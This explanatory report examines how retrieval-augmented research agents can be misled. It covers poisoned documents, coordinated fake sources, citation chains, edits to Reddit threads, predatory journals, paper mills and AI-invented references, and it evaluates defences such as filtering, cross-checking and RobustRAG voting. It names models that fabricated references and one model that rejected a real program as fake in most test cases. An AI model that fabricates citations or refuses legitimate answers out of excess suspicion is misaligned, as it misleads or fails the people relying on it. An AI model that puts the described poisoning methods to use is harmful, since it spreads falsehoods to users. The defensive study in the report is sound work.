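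Zou and colleagues added five planted texts per targeted question to a database of 2.68 million genuine texts. The system then gave the attacker's chosen answer to 97 percent of the targeted questions from the Natural Questions set of factual questions. The simulated attacker could not read the database or query the retriever or the model. The five texts for each question were only about two in a million of those in the database, but the model receives only the few texts the system retrieves.

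An attack can succeed with only one planted text. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, tried the same kind of attack with one planted passage among ten. It succeeded on 37 to 38 percent of Natural Questions and 76 to 80 percent of questions about recent news. What the models already knew may explain some of the gap, since one of the two models tested could answer 30 percent of Natural Questions without documents but only 8 percent of the news questions. More recent work, such as *ToxicRAG* (2026), focuses on attacks that use one document per question.

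### One bad page among real results

A search agent can look for more evidence after it retrieves a false page. *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this helps. The team used language models to write 300 test cases, 60 for each of five risks: misinformation, hidden instructions to the agent, advertising, bias and harmful advice. In each case the agent received an innocent question, and its first search returned five genuine web pages and one unreliable page. Any later searches returned only genuine pages. The team tested 17 models in three agent designs and ran each case three times.

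GPT-4.1-mini produced the harmful result in 90.5 percent of runs when it answered from a single fixed search. The rate fell to 77.8 percent when the model could choose to search up to three times, and to 57.4 percent in a deep research design that planned its queries and reviewed the results. The safest combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with optional searches, produced the harmful result in 4.6 percent of runs.

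These rates do not estimate how often ordinary searches mislead people. Dong and colleagues kept only the test cases that had already succeeded against Qwen3-8B, a small open model, so the set is harder than a random sample of bad pages. But they did not ask for persuasive pages, whereas a determined attacker would.

They also found that 4.3 percent of 8,933 highly ranked pages in real search results came from content farms or similarly poor sites. With access to search, Qwen3-8B changed its yes-or-no answer on 46 of 1,000 health questions, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment.

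Agents resisted hidden instructions much better than false claims. In the deep research design, GPT-4.1-mini followed hidden instructions in 9 percent of runs and repeated misinformation in 77 percent. Developers train models to ignore commands they find in web pages, but this training doesn't apply to a false trial result, which contains no command.

### Sources that appear to agree

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied what makes a false claim convincing. They wrote 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, each paired with a product or service that an attacker might want an agent to recommend. They replaced either the top result or the top three of ten with planted pages and counted how often each of 13 models recommended the attacker's choice.

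The table gives the success rates for six of the models. A forged authority is one page that imitates an institution. The agreeing sources are three pages that support the same claim without mentioning one another, such as one from an institution, one from a news site and one from a forum. In the citation chain, a review cites the forged authority and a forum post cites both.

| Model | All attacks | Forged authority | Three agreeing sources | Citation chain |
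|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8% | 0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1% | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |
| Average of all 13 | 13.4% | 14.2% | 24.8% | 37.2% |

The overall rates are lower because they include three attacks that rarely worked. Two used text hidden in the page, and one used a misleading search summary.

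In a further test on Gemini 3 Flash, the agreeing-sources attack succeeded 39 percent of the time with one planted page, 55 percent with two and 77 percent with three. Repeating a single forged authority two or three times had almost no effect, nor did changing the planted pages' position in the list. The model apparently discounted exact copies but treated differently worded pages as separate evidence.

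The two most resistant models seem to have avoided the attacks in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged some search results as possibly coordinated and used the others to answer. GPT-5.4-mini searched only 1.4 times per case on average, and Chen and colleagues suggest that it relied on information from its training.

GPT-5.4-mini also wrote the planted pages and judged every answer, which could have favoured it. Claude Opus 4.7 checked a sample of its judgments and agreed with all of them. The success rates leave out weaker effects. In 15 percent of failed citation-chain attacks, the answer still moved noticeably towards the attacker's claim.

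### A few words on a page anyone can edit

An attacker may be able to add text to an existing page instead of publishing a new one. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that research agents often retrieve the same Reddit threads and other public pages for many questions on one topic. Anyone can comment on such a thread.

The researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software and restaurants, through three open research agents that used GPT-4o-mini. For each agent and topic, they chose the user-written page that the agent had retrieved most often. Their software then added about 13 words to that page's search summary to promote an invented product or business, without changing the real page.

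| Agent | Runs that retrieved the altered page | Reports that named the invented product, when retrieved | Reports that named it, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The last column is the product of the other two, which correspond to the retrieval and generation conditions. The 38 to 51 percent of reports given in the paper's abstract counts only runs that retrieved the altered page. Across all runs, the rate was 22 to 37 percent.

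When the agents read full Reddit threads and the planted text made up at most 4 percent of what they retrieved, 18 to 31 percent of all reports named the invented product. (For this test the team altered three pages per topic and added about 130 words to each.)

After an early draft of the study became public, moderators of a Reddit community about medical supplements recognised that people were already trying this in their community. Zhang and colleagues then tested Co-STORM on 460 questions adapted from such communities. Ten percent of its reports recommended a supplement that does not exist. Co-STORM retrieved the planted text in only 21.5 percent of runs, which is why most of the other attempts failed.

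The team did not attack commercial products, because that would have meant posting false claims on the public web. They could only compare the products' citations. User-written pages made up 12.1 percent of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports and 0.4 percent in OpenAI Deep Research's, so OpenAI's product is probably less exposed to this attack.

Companies already write pages for AI systems to quote, a practice called generative engine optimisation. *GEO-Flag* (2026) used a detector to look for signs of this in Google results and in pages retrieved by Gemini. It flagged 8.9 percent of all pages and 16.4 percent of those with a 2026 modification date. Pages written this way may still be accurate. *GEOHunter* (2026) maps a real promotional network and explains that operators don't need their own websites, because they can publish on platforms that AI search already treats as reliable.

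### How far this applies to scholarly databases

Nobody appears to have published an attack test on a research agent that searches a live scholarly database. The closest experiment is *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* (2024), which added planted documents to a random sample of about 2 million PubMed abstracts and to two smaller medical collections. It found that retrieval from these collections was vulnerable to the planted documents. Many of those documents, such as invented personal records and passages aimed at general-knowledge questions, had little to do with medicine. The experiment therefore helps show whether planted documents would be retrieved, but it provides little evidence about whether a model would accept a fabricated trial as real.

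Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, bypassed search to test only how documents affect a model's answers. They gave models health documents that experts had labelled helpful or harmful, along with false versions written by a language model. The false versions made answers much less accurate, but the models could still answer well if they also received helpful documents. Falsehoods about COVID-19 misled the models less than other health falsehoods, perhaps because developers had trained them on that subject.

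In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues considered another target, the knowledge graphs that researchers build from medical papers. These graphs map relationships, such as which drugs treat which diseases, and scientists use them to look for new hypotheses. A false paper could affect such a graph even if no one read the paper.

Getting a planted document retrieved is probably harder in a scholarly database than on the web. No one can add a comment to a PubMed record, so an attacker has to get a whole paper or preprint accepted, although the bixonimania preprints were accepted within days. In the study of research agents, no run on weight-loss supplements retrieved the altered page, probably because health authorities' websites dominate that topic. A database's size may also protect it. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) cites a comparison of 13 attacks,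 which were less effective against larger collections. That protection would be weaker for subjects with few papers.

But once an agent has retrieved a planted paper, it may accept the paper's claims more readily than those on a web page. The attackers that Chen and colleagues simulated had to imitate an institution, whereas a paper in a scholarly database has a real DOI and looks like any other record. It also tends to last longer than a forum comment, which a moderator can delete in seconds.

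### Filtering out bad sources

The simplest defence is to remove suspect documents before the model reads them. An agent can block whole websites, ask a model to screen each result, or run a statistical test for unnatural text.

Zhang and colleagues blocked eight sites with user-written content, including Reddit, Wikipedia and YouTube, which stops any attack that depends on those sites. Co-STORM then used 10.2 sources per question instead of 12.5, because it did not search for replacements. Its reports scored 4.26 out of 5 for quality, down from 4.30, though Zhang and colleagues doubt that the score captures what personal experience adds to a report. For a literature agent, the equivalent would be blocking all preprints, which would also remove many of the newest findings.

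Screening by a model is more selective. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini check every search result, and it caught 44 percent of the unreliable pages. That cut the attacks' success roughly in half, though mainly because the pages' faults were poorly hidden. A reminder in the agent's prompt that some websites are unreliable had almost no effect. GPT-4.1-mini could therefore recognise many bad pages when that was its only task, yet it still relied on them when answering a question. Tay's chatbots similarly overlooked a retraction stamp until someone asked about it. According to Zhang and colleagues, screening every page would increase model calls by 33 to 61 percent in the three open research agents.

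Statistical filters often use perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Some early attacks were easy to detect because they produced garbled text with high perplexity. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) proposes retrieving extra documents and filtering them by perplexity and similarity to one another. But in the Reddit experiment the planted text was more fluent than real users' comments, so a filter that removed high-perplexity text would have discarded genuine comments and kept the planted ones. Fabricated papers written by a language model would probably pass such a filter too.

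*CamoDocs* (2026), which disguises planted documents to get past existing defences, found that defences that delete a lot of text also make a system much less useful when it depends on retrieved documents.

### Checking sources against one another

An agent can also keep every document and look for conflicts. It identifies the claim its answer depends on, searches for other sources on the same point and compares them. If they disagree, it can investigate further, report the disagreement or decline to answer.

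More searching can make a model much harder to mislead. In one of Dong and colleagues' tests, attacks on GPT-4.1-mini succeeded about 74 percent of the time when it could stop searching early, even with a limit of nine searches. When it had to use all nine, the rate fell to 37 percent. But a model that searches more than another is not always harder to mislead. In Chen and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-V4-Pro searched more than three times as often as GPT-5.4-mini and was misled more often.

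Chen and colleagues also prompted agents to examine and compare their sources and look for hidden instructions. The attacks' success rate fell from 31 to 25 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20 to 13 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 17 to 6 percent for MiniMax-M2.7.

A suspicious agent may also reject true claims. In a side test, Chen and colleagues asked models for add-ons to OpenClaw, a real program for running AI agents. With no planted pages, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answer in any of ten cases, and in eight it rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons as fake or unsafe. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten well, but when the team planted pages about an invented add-on, the model told the user how to install it every time. *PRA-RAG* (2026) avoids rewarding such refusals by requiring a defence to keep a minimum accuracy as well as resist attacks.

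Comparing sources fails if the attacker also supplies the other sources. *FORGE* (2026) describes an attack in which several planted documents each contribute part of an argument, so that together they look like independent evidence for one conclusion. The false conclusion can then enter a research agent's plan and influence its later searches.

### Answering from each passage separately

Ordinary RAG puts all the retrieved passages into one prompt, where a single planted passage can influence how the model interprets the others. RobustRAG, the defence that Xiang and colleagues developed, prevents this by keeping them apart:

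1. The software divides the passages into groups, normally with one passage in each.
2. The model answers the question from each group separately and can reply "I don't know".
3. The software extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. A planted passage can add only one to any keyword's count, however often it repeats the word.
4. The software discards the rare keywords, and the model writes a final answer from the rest without seeing the passages again.

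For a question with fixed options, the last two steps amount to a majority vote. Suppose the physician asks whether statins lower mortality in people over 75, and the right answer is yes. The agent retrieves ten passages, eight genuine and two planted to support "no".

| State of the genuine evidence | Genuine votes (yes, no, don't know) | Planted votes for "no" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly agrees | 6, 1, 1 | 2 | Yes, by 6 to 3 |
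| Divided | 4, 3, 1 | 2 | No, by 5 to 4 |

Both cases have the same number of planted passages, but these change the result only when the genuine evidence is divided. Xiang and colleagues turn this into a guarantee. If the winning answer's lead among the genuine passages (*m*) is greater than the number of planted passages (*k′*), planted text cannot change the result, whatever it contains. With two planted passages, the guarantee covers the first case, where the lead is 5, but not the second, where it is 1.

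With one planted passage among ten, RobustRAG could guarantee a correct answer to about 70 percent of multiple-choice questions and 26 to 38 percent of questions with short written answers. The guarantee is lower for written answers partly because the planted passage can interfere with the keywords in more ways. The defence did better in practice than it guaranteed, and at most 15 percent of the attacks the team tried succeeded. It could not guarantee any correct answers when five of the ten passages were planted.

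Without an attack, RobustRAG was usually about as accurate as ordinary RAG on questions with short answers, and 7 points less accurate in the worst case. The loss was larger for longer texts. The keyword method lowered one model's score for writing biographies from 78 to 65 out of 100. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG to answer.

Separating passages would also make it harder for a research agent to combine them. If the physician asks how many patients over 75 died across all the trials, no single passage contains the total. Xiang and colleagues did not test questions that need several passages, but they suggest splitting such questions into smaller ones.

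### Later attacks on the vote

*Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) tested a newer attack against a defence modelled on RobustRAG. With one planted document, the attack still succeeded in 43, 39 and 20 percent of cases on three sets of questions. This is consistent with the guarantee, which covers only questions where the genuine passages have a clear lead. If nine of ten passages do not address the question, those nine produce the answer "I don't know", and the planted passage wins with the only vote.

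*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025), which proposes a competing defence, reports that attacks on RobustRAG succeeded 73 to 80 percent of the time. The proportion of planted passages varied across its experiments, and these results probably come from cases with too many planted passages for RobustRAG's voting to work.

A vote also protects only a single decision. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) explains why the usual guarantee does not hold when a system votes on which documents to retrieve. The system passes several documents to the model, so a planted document may succeed even if it ranks fifth. An agent that selects twenty papers to read has the same weakness.

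### When many passages repeat one paper

The case for a majority vote depends on the passages being independent, meaning that an error in one does not make the same error more likely in another. Suppose each of ten passages has a 20 percent chance of being wrong on a yes-or-no question. If the errors are independent, six or more passages will be wrong only about 0.6 percent of the time. If all ten take their answer from the same paper, they will all be wrong 20 percent of the time, and the vote will be no more reliable than a single passage.

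*Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) assumes that most retrieved passages are genuine. It argues that attacks requiring a majority of planted passages are impractical because inserting and maintaining so many documents takes too many resources. On the web, this is becoming easier. Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker can publish a few coordinated pages with little effort, while the defender has to check the sources behind every answer.

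In the scholarly literature, an attacker might need to plant only one paper, because other authors would repeat its claims in good faith. Suppose a fabricated trial finds that statins do not help people over 75, and five reviews cite the result. A physician's agent retrieves the trial, the five reviews and four sound studies that found a benefit. The attacker planted only one of these passages, well within the number that RobustRAG can normally tolerate, but the false result wins the vote six to four because the reviews repeat it. The outcome would be the same if the original result were an honest mistake.

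Chen and colleagues' results suggest that agents are poorly prepared for this. Exact copies of a page did not make Gemini 3 Flash more likely to accept a claim, but planted sources that differed from one another did. Reviews of a trial also differ, in their authors, journals and wording. The citation chain, in which later pages openly relied on the first, was the most successful attack on average.

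The agent would do better to count studies instead of passages. If it traced the five reviews back to the fabricated trial and counted them all as one vote, the sound studies would win by four to one. Chen and colleagues recommend checking the origin of claims in this way, and argue that instructions in a prompt cannot replace such checks.

Tracing claims takes extra work because the agent has to read each paper's references and determine which one supports the claim. Many reviews also pool several trials, so one false trial may have changed their conclusion only slightly or not at all. Counting such a review as a copy of the false trial would discard evidence from the sound trials it includes.

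Even a vote among separate studies is vulnerable to repeated errors, because the same model reads all of them. If it misinterprets a term or a common type of table, it can make the same mistake in many studies. An attacker who fabricated several trials, with different authors and data, would also still get several votes.

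## Predatory journals, paper mills and references to papers that do not exist

Many more people have a reason to publish a bad paper than to plant one to deceive an AI system. Some journals and businesses sell publications to researchers, who need them to win jobs and grants. An agent finds these papers alongside sound work. Language models also invent references, which some authors publish without checking.

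### Journals that skip peer review

A predatory journal charges authors to publish and does little or none of the peer review it advertises. Some authors submit to it because they want an easy publication, while others mistake it for a genuine journal. Its papers are not all wrong, but independent experts have checked them little or not at all.

Papers in predatory journals can reach PubMed through PubMed Central. NIH requires the researchers it funds to deposit their accepted manuscripts there, whichever journal accepted them, and each manuscript then gets a PubMed record. If an NIH-funded team published a statin trial in a predatory journal, a physician's AI agent could find it in PubMed even though NLM had never assessed the journal. Limiting the search to MEDLINE would exclude that trial, but it would also exclude preprints and sound papers from journals that are only in PubMed Central.

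Subscription databases that select their journals can also include fraudulent ones. Scopus indexed a journal with a fake editorial board and a sham archive, and removed it only after journalists asked about it, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2025).

A hijacked journal imitates a real one. Someone copies the real journal's title and ISSN (the number that identifies a journal), sets up a website and collects fees from authors who think they are submitting to the original. Retraction Watch's list of these imitations had more than 400 entries by May 2026 (Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026)). If an index takes in papers from the imitation website, their records carry the real journal's name. An agent that looked up the journal's reputation would then judge these papers by the reputation of the real journal.

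### Whether to block journals by name

An agent could compare each paper's ISSN with a blacklist of predatory journals and discard the matches. This takes one quick lookup per paper and needs no judgment from the model. It also removes unreviewed papers before the model reads them, which matters because models often use bad sources they have read.

The main objection is that someone has to decide which journals are predatory. Jeffrey Beall, a librarian at the University of Colorado Denver, kept the best-known list until January 2017. Critics complained that the list depended on one person's judgment and was unfair to new journals with little money, especially in poorer countries. A clumsy website and an unfamiliar editorial board can indicate fraud or just a small budget.

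In 2013, the journalist John Bohannon tested 304 open-access journals for *Science* by sending them versions of a fake, badly flawed paper about a cancer drug. Of the publishers on Beall's list that finished reviewing it, 82 percent accepted it, so the list was good at identifying careless publishers. But nearly one in five rejected the paper, and an agent using the list would have discarded everything they published. The Directory of Open Access Journals, a list of approved journals, also included careless publishers. About 45 percent of its publishers that finished reviewing the paper accepted it, and the directory has since tightened its rules.

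Blacklists also handle hijacked journals badly. The imitation and the original share an ISSN, so blocking one blocks both. Nor do blacklists exclude fabricated papers published in good journals.

### Paper mills in established journals

Besides fabricated papers, paper mills sell authorship of papers that are ready for publication. In 2026, journalists at Novaator, an Estonian science news site, secured a place as an author in 20 days with a few WhatsApp messages and 800 US dollars, according to Daily Baltic's *Paper mills may influence what AI systems tell users* (2026).

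*Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (Mohasel Arjomandi, 2026) reports that journals retracted 246 papers for reasons connected with paper mills in 2020 and 6,782 in 2023. The number of such papers that journals catch depends on how hard they look. Anton Sokolov, a doctoral student in Tallinn who studies retractions, told the Estonian broadcaster ERR that journals now retract about two papers in every thousand each year. He regards this as a measure of "cleanup", not of how many bad papers remain.

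The number of uncorrected paper-mill papers may well be growing. Retraction Watch reports that a 2025 *PNAS* study by Richardson and colleagues found that paper mills' output was increasing faster than journals' efforts to correct it.

Sales of authorship leave especially little evidence. Sokolov collected nearly 15,000 retraction records in computer science. Fewer than 2 percent concerned misconduct over authorship, while about seven in ten mentioned problems with peer review. He points out that buyers and sellers make their deals in private conversations, and that publishers usually cite only what they can prove.

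An agent gains little by checking whether a paper appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, because a trial report from a paper mill can have a valid DOI, a MEDLINE record and a respected publisher.

### Retracted references as a warning sign

Papers that cite retracted work might deserve extra suspicion. Papers from paper mills often cite one another, and a careless author may not notice that a journal has retracted a source. The Feet of Clay Detector, a tool created by the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac, searches for papers that cite retracted work, and Cabanac has commented publicly on more than 1,700 of them.

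Mohasel Arjomandi tested whether citing retracted papers predicts a paper's own later retraction. The study covered 10.5 million biomedical papers published from 2015 to 2023 and still unretracted at the end of January 2024. It counted how many of each paper's references had been retracted by that date, then checked which of the papers journals retracted by 30 October 2026. Earlier studies were retrospective, so they could include papers that journals retracted together with the work they cited.

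| Retracted papers cited | Papers | Retracted later | Rate | Rate without reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,277,289 | 3,640 | 0.035% | 0.036% |
| 1 | 187,735 | 502 | 0.27% | 0.35% |
| 2 | 23,200 | 119 | 0.51% | 0.79% |
| 3 or 4 | 6,175 | 51 | 0.83% | 1.52% |
| 5 or more | 1,451 | 11 | 0.76% | 2.27% |

Papers that cited retracted work were later retracted about nine times as often as other papers. Part of the difference came from journals that retract many papers at once, because papers in the same journal tend to cite one another. When Mohasel Arjomandi compared papers from the same journal and year, those that cited retracted work still had three times the odds of retraction. Longer reference lists did not explain the difference.

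A retracted reference is still a poor basis for screening papers, because the risk of retraction is small even when it is nine times higher. At the study's rates, about 2,080 of every 100,000 papers cite retracted work, and journals later retract six or seven of them. Journals also retract about 35 of the other 97,920. An agent that rejected every paper with a retracted reference would therefore discard about 320 papers for each later retraction it avoided, and would miss 84 percent of the retractions. For half of the rejected papers to be retracted later, a retracted reference would have to raise the risk about 1,400 times.

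Stricter thresholds help only a little. Of the 1,000 papers with the most citations to retracted work, journals later retracted nine. Leaving out reviews raised this to 22, because reviews have long reference lists and journals almost never retract them.

More of the flagged papers may be unreliable than were later retracted, because the study followed papers for less than three years and journals never retract some papers that deserve it. Even if the true number were ten times as high, only about 3 percent of papers with a retracted reference would be unreliable.

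An agent should still check a review's references for retractions before quoting it, because the review can pass on a retracted result even if it is never retracted itself.

Mohasel Arjomandi also ranked papers by how often their journals had retracted papers in the past. With a start date of September 2023, just before a wave of mass retractions, this worked much better than counting retracted references, and journals later retracted 6.8 percent of the top 1,000 papers. With a start date of January 2024, after the wave, they retracted only one of the top 1,000. This matters for journal blacklists because a journal's past retractions can predict new ones well while publishers are cleaning up the journal, but hardly at all a few months later.

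### An audit of 111 million references

A language model asked for references can invent a paper, giving it a plausible title, real researchers' names and a suitable journal. It may also mix details of a real paper with false ones. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often such references appear in scholarly papers. They examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology preprints), SSRN (mainly social science preprints) and PubMed Central.

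Their method looks for titles that do not exist:

1. Software extracts the title of each reference and searches for it in a combined copy of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This step found 95.1 percent of the references.
2. GPT-4o-mini removes items that are probably not scholarly works and repairs titles that the software misread. After another search, 1.54 percent remained unmatched.
3. The team looks for the rest on Google Scholar. A reference passes if there is a clear match or if several papers have cited a work with that title.
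4. The team compares the share still unmatched with the share before language models came into wide use, and counts only the increase.

The last step is necessary because some real references never match, such as those to obscure books or with badly garbled titles. Their share was steady until late 2022 and then rose, most steeply from the middle of 2024. By August 2025 the increase had reached these levels:

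| Source | References examined | Increase in unmatched references | Estimated invented references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed Central | 19.2 million, from a 10% sample of papers | 0.27% | 8,140 |
| arXiv | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| SSRN | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| bioRxiv | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |

These add up to 12,738 invented references a month. Zhao and colleagues assumed that the trends continued until December and arrived at 146,932 for 2025. This figure is a statistical estimate, partly projected from data that ended in August, rather than a count of references that someone checked. Nearly two-thirds of the August total depends on the sample from PubMed Central.

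The method doesn't require judging each reference, but if anything else made references harder to match after 2022, it would count those as invented too. Zhao and colleagues found good evidence that language models were the main cause. In arXiv, fields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more unmatched references, and the same was true of individual papers. They consider their figure a lower bound because the method misses references that have a real title but invented authors or a false journal.

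A second audit, published in *The Lancet*, found far fewer invented references. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues searched 2.5 million open-access PubMed Central papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. They found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers, among 97.1 million references they could verify, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*. Zhao and colleagues estimated twice as many invented references in PubMed Central in a single month.

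Much of the gap probably comes from what each team counted. Topaz's team used AI to separate individual fabrications from formatting differences such as shortened titles, so it may have missed many doubtful cases. The increase Zhao and colleagues found could include references to real papers whose titles a language model had changed beyond recognition. The true number for medicine is very uncertain, but both audits found that the sharpest rise began in mid-2024. In Topaz's data, one paper in 2,828 had an invented reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026 (Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026)).

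Neither preprint moderators nor journals stop most of these references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79 percent of them get past arXiv's moderators, who do not routinely check reference lists. The team also checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had contained unmatched references, and found that 85 percent of those references were still there.

The invented references are also spread thinly across papers. Most of the increase came from papers in which no more than a tenth of the references were unmatched, and very few papers had mostly invented references. An agent therefore cannot avoid the problem by discarding a small group of obviously bad papers, and one invented reference does not show that the rest of a paper is wrong.

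### PubMed numbers turned into false references

In September 2025 *PNAS* published a commentary by two researchers in Israel on immune tissue in the ageing brain, which it retracted on 6 July 2026. *谁的锅？* ("Whose fault is it?"; 李 and 梅, 2026) describes the journal's notice. Editors had noticed references they could not verify, and the researchers acknowledged using Microsoft Copilot to turn the PubMed IDs of their sources into formatted references. They had not checked the result before submitting it. Public databases had no record of most of the dozen or so papers in the reference list.

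The authors had also used AI to generate the commentary's only numbered figure mentioned in the notice, which broke a separate *PNAS* rule.

The only reliable way to format a reference from a PubMed ID is to look the ID up, because the ID is a serial number that contains no information about the paper's title or authors. PubMed's API does this in one call, and reference managers have done it for years. Copilot probably wrote the references without a lookup, or after one that failed, and filled in the details from patterns learned in training.

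The papers the authors meant to cite may therefore have been real and relevant. This differs from asking a chatbot for evidence and publishing whatever it supplies, but readers still can't use the references to find the evidence. A research agent runs the same risk whenever it has an identifier and its lookup fails.

The two editors of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* and their deputy also cited nonexistent articles, in an editorial on academic freedom. Retraction Watch reports that the publisher, Taylor & Francis, retracted the editorial in November 2026 after the three failed to explain the errors. In *האקדמיות בארה"ב*, בליזובסקי (2026) writes that the US National Academies delayed a report on retractions the same month because *Science* had found sources in it that looked fabricated. The report recommends that journals resolve complaints about flawed papers within 25 weeks,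 while a retraction now takes about three years.

Most journals have not acted on the invented references they published. 李 and 梅 note that when Topaz's audit appeared in May 2026, 98.4 percent of the affected papers had neither a correction nor a retraction. One paper in *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences* credits a cofounder of Retraction Watch with an article in *Nature* that does not exist. A year after publication, the journal had not updated the paper (Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026)).

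### How an invented paper gets a record

An invented reference can end up in Google Scholar without anyone trying to put it there. When a paper cites a work that Google Scholar has no copy of, the search engine can create an entry from the reference alone, marked "[CITATION]". This is useful for old books and papers that are not online, but the software cannot distinguish an obscure work from an imaginary one, so a title that a language model made up can get an entry too.

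Cabanac found out about one such reference from an automatic Google Scholar alert that the *International Dental Journal* had cited his work. This surprised him because he studies fabricated papers, not dentistry. The cited title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 and never formally published, according to Naddaf and Quill in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*.

Zhao and colleagues found references to nonexistent papers that Google Scholar already lists as cited by other papers. The rate of such references has risen steeply since 2024 in all four of their sources. Someone who checks a doubtful title in Google Scholar may now find an entry, perhaps with a citation count, and conclude that the paper exists. They may then cite it too, which raises the count.

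The audit itself could make this error. It accepted an unmatched title if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it. This rule is sensible for a rare book, but an invented paper would also pass if enough authors had copied the reference. As these copied references accumulate, the audit's method will miss more invented papers.

Checking the author's name does not help much either. Invented references are less likely than real ones to name a researcher with a publication record, but the published researchers they do name tend to be prominent, with 69 percent more publications than those in comparable real references. An agent that took a well-known name as a sign of quality would be more easily deceived by these references.

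PubMed and Crossref are better places to check whether a paper exists, because publishers submit most of their records and a mention in another paper's reference list does not create one. A missing record is weaker evidence that a work does not exist, because many real books, reports and older papers have no DOI and fall outside PubMed's subjects. Crossref's indexing faults in 2026 also hid real papers for days at a time. A record shows only that a paper exists, not that its research is sound, since a predatory journal can register a DOI as easily as a reputable journal can.

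Comparing several models' answers can also expose invented references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked 69,557 references from ten commercial models and found that accuracy rose from 16.5 to 95.6 percent when at least three models agreed on a reference. But models probably agree most often on famous papers, so this test would reject many real but little-known ones. The study also found that invented references tend to list fewer authors, averaging 1.81.

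### Whether invented references are disappearing

Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (28 November 2026) carried the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". Models have improved since the first chatbots. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a study by Walters and Wilder in which 55 percent of GPT-3.5's references were entirely invented, compared with 18 percent of GPT-4's. Current agents can avoid inventing references by copying each one from a database record.

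Models still make up author names when working from memory. *Dreaming Up Authors* (November 2026) asked three leading models who wrote papers sampled from different fields. The fewer citations a paper had, the more often the models made up its authors. An agent whose database is down also has to rely on its model's memory, which is least reliable for the little-cited papers it most needs to look up.

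The published literature does not yet show a decline in invented references. Topaz found an increase in early 2026, and *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Hua and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 17 invented references at that year's main US conference on computing education, up from 3 the year before. The 17 references appeared in 2.3 percent of the conference's papers.

These counts are compatible with the headline, because a fall in newly invented references would take months to show up in journals. Papers published in early 2026 mostly reflect the tools of 2025, and none of these audits covers work written with the models of late 2026.

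It is less clear that search tools will cause that fall. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI search and research assistants may have contributed to the rise in mid-2024 by making it easy to generate a reference list automatically. This is only a guess from the timing, and authors may instead have started asking ordinary chatbots for references more often.

Publishers and conferences have also begun to check references. The machine-learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS used automated reference checks in 2026 and passed suspect references to human reviewers, according to *CiteAnchor* (2026). The *Science* family of journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* told the news site STAT that they also have tools for checking references. arXiv announced a ban for researchers who submit invented references. Such checks could reduce new cases even if some models continue to invent references.

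Invented references already in print will stay there unless journals correct them, so agents will keep finding them in the papers they read. Checking titles also won't reveal when an author cites a real paper for a claim that is not in it. Zhao and colleagues consider this more common than an invented title and much harder to detect, because someone has to read the cited paper to notice.

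## Building an agent that checks its sources and survives outages

Ordinary software around the model can catch many of these failures. One workable design for an agent answering the physician's question about statins has seven steps:

1. Search two indexes at the same time.
2. Record whether each one returned papers, found nothing or failed.
3. Retry failed calls after growing delays.
4. If the calls keep failing, search a local copy of an index and note its date.
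5. Look up the DOI of every paper it plans to cite.
6. Check each paper for a retraction notice just before citing it.
7. Tell the physician what it could not check.

Published tools already carry out most of these steps separately. Nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence during a real outage, so estimates of its benefit come from arithmetic and tests of individual steps.

### Searching two indexes

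PubMed and OpenAlex are a sensible pair for a medical question because different organisations run them and each keeps its own data. An agent can save calls by searching one and turning to the other only after a failure. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine-learning research system that switches from Semantic Scholar to OpenAlex to Google Scholar in this way. But such an agent won't switch if PubMed returns a success code with 14 trials instead of 31.

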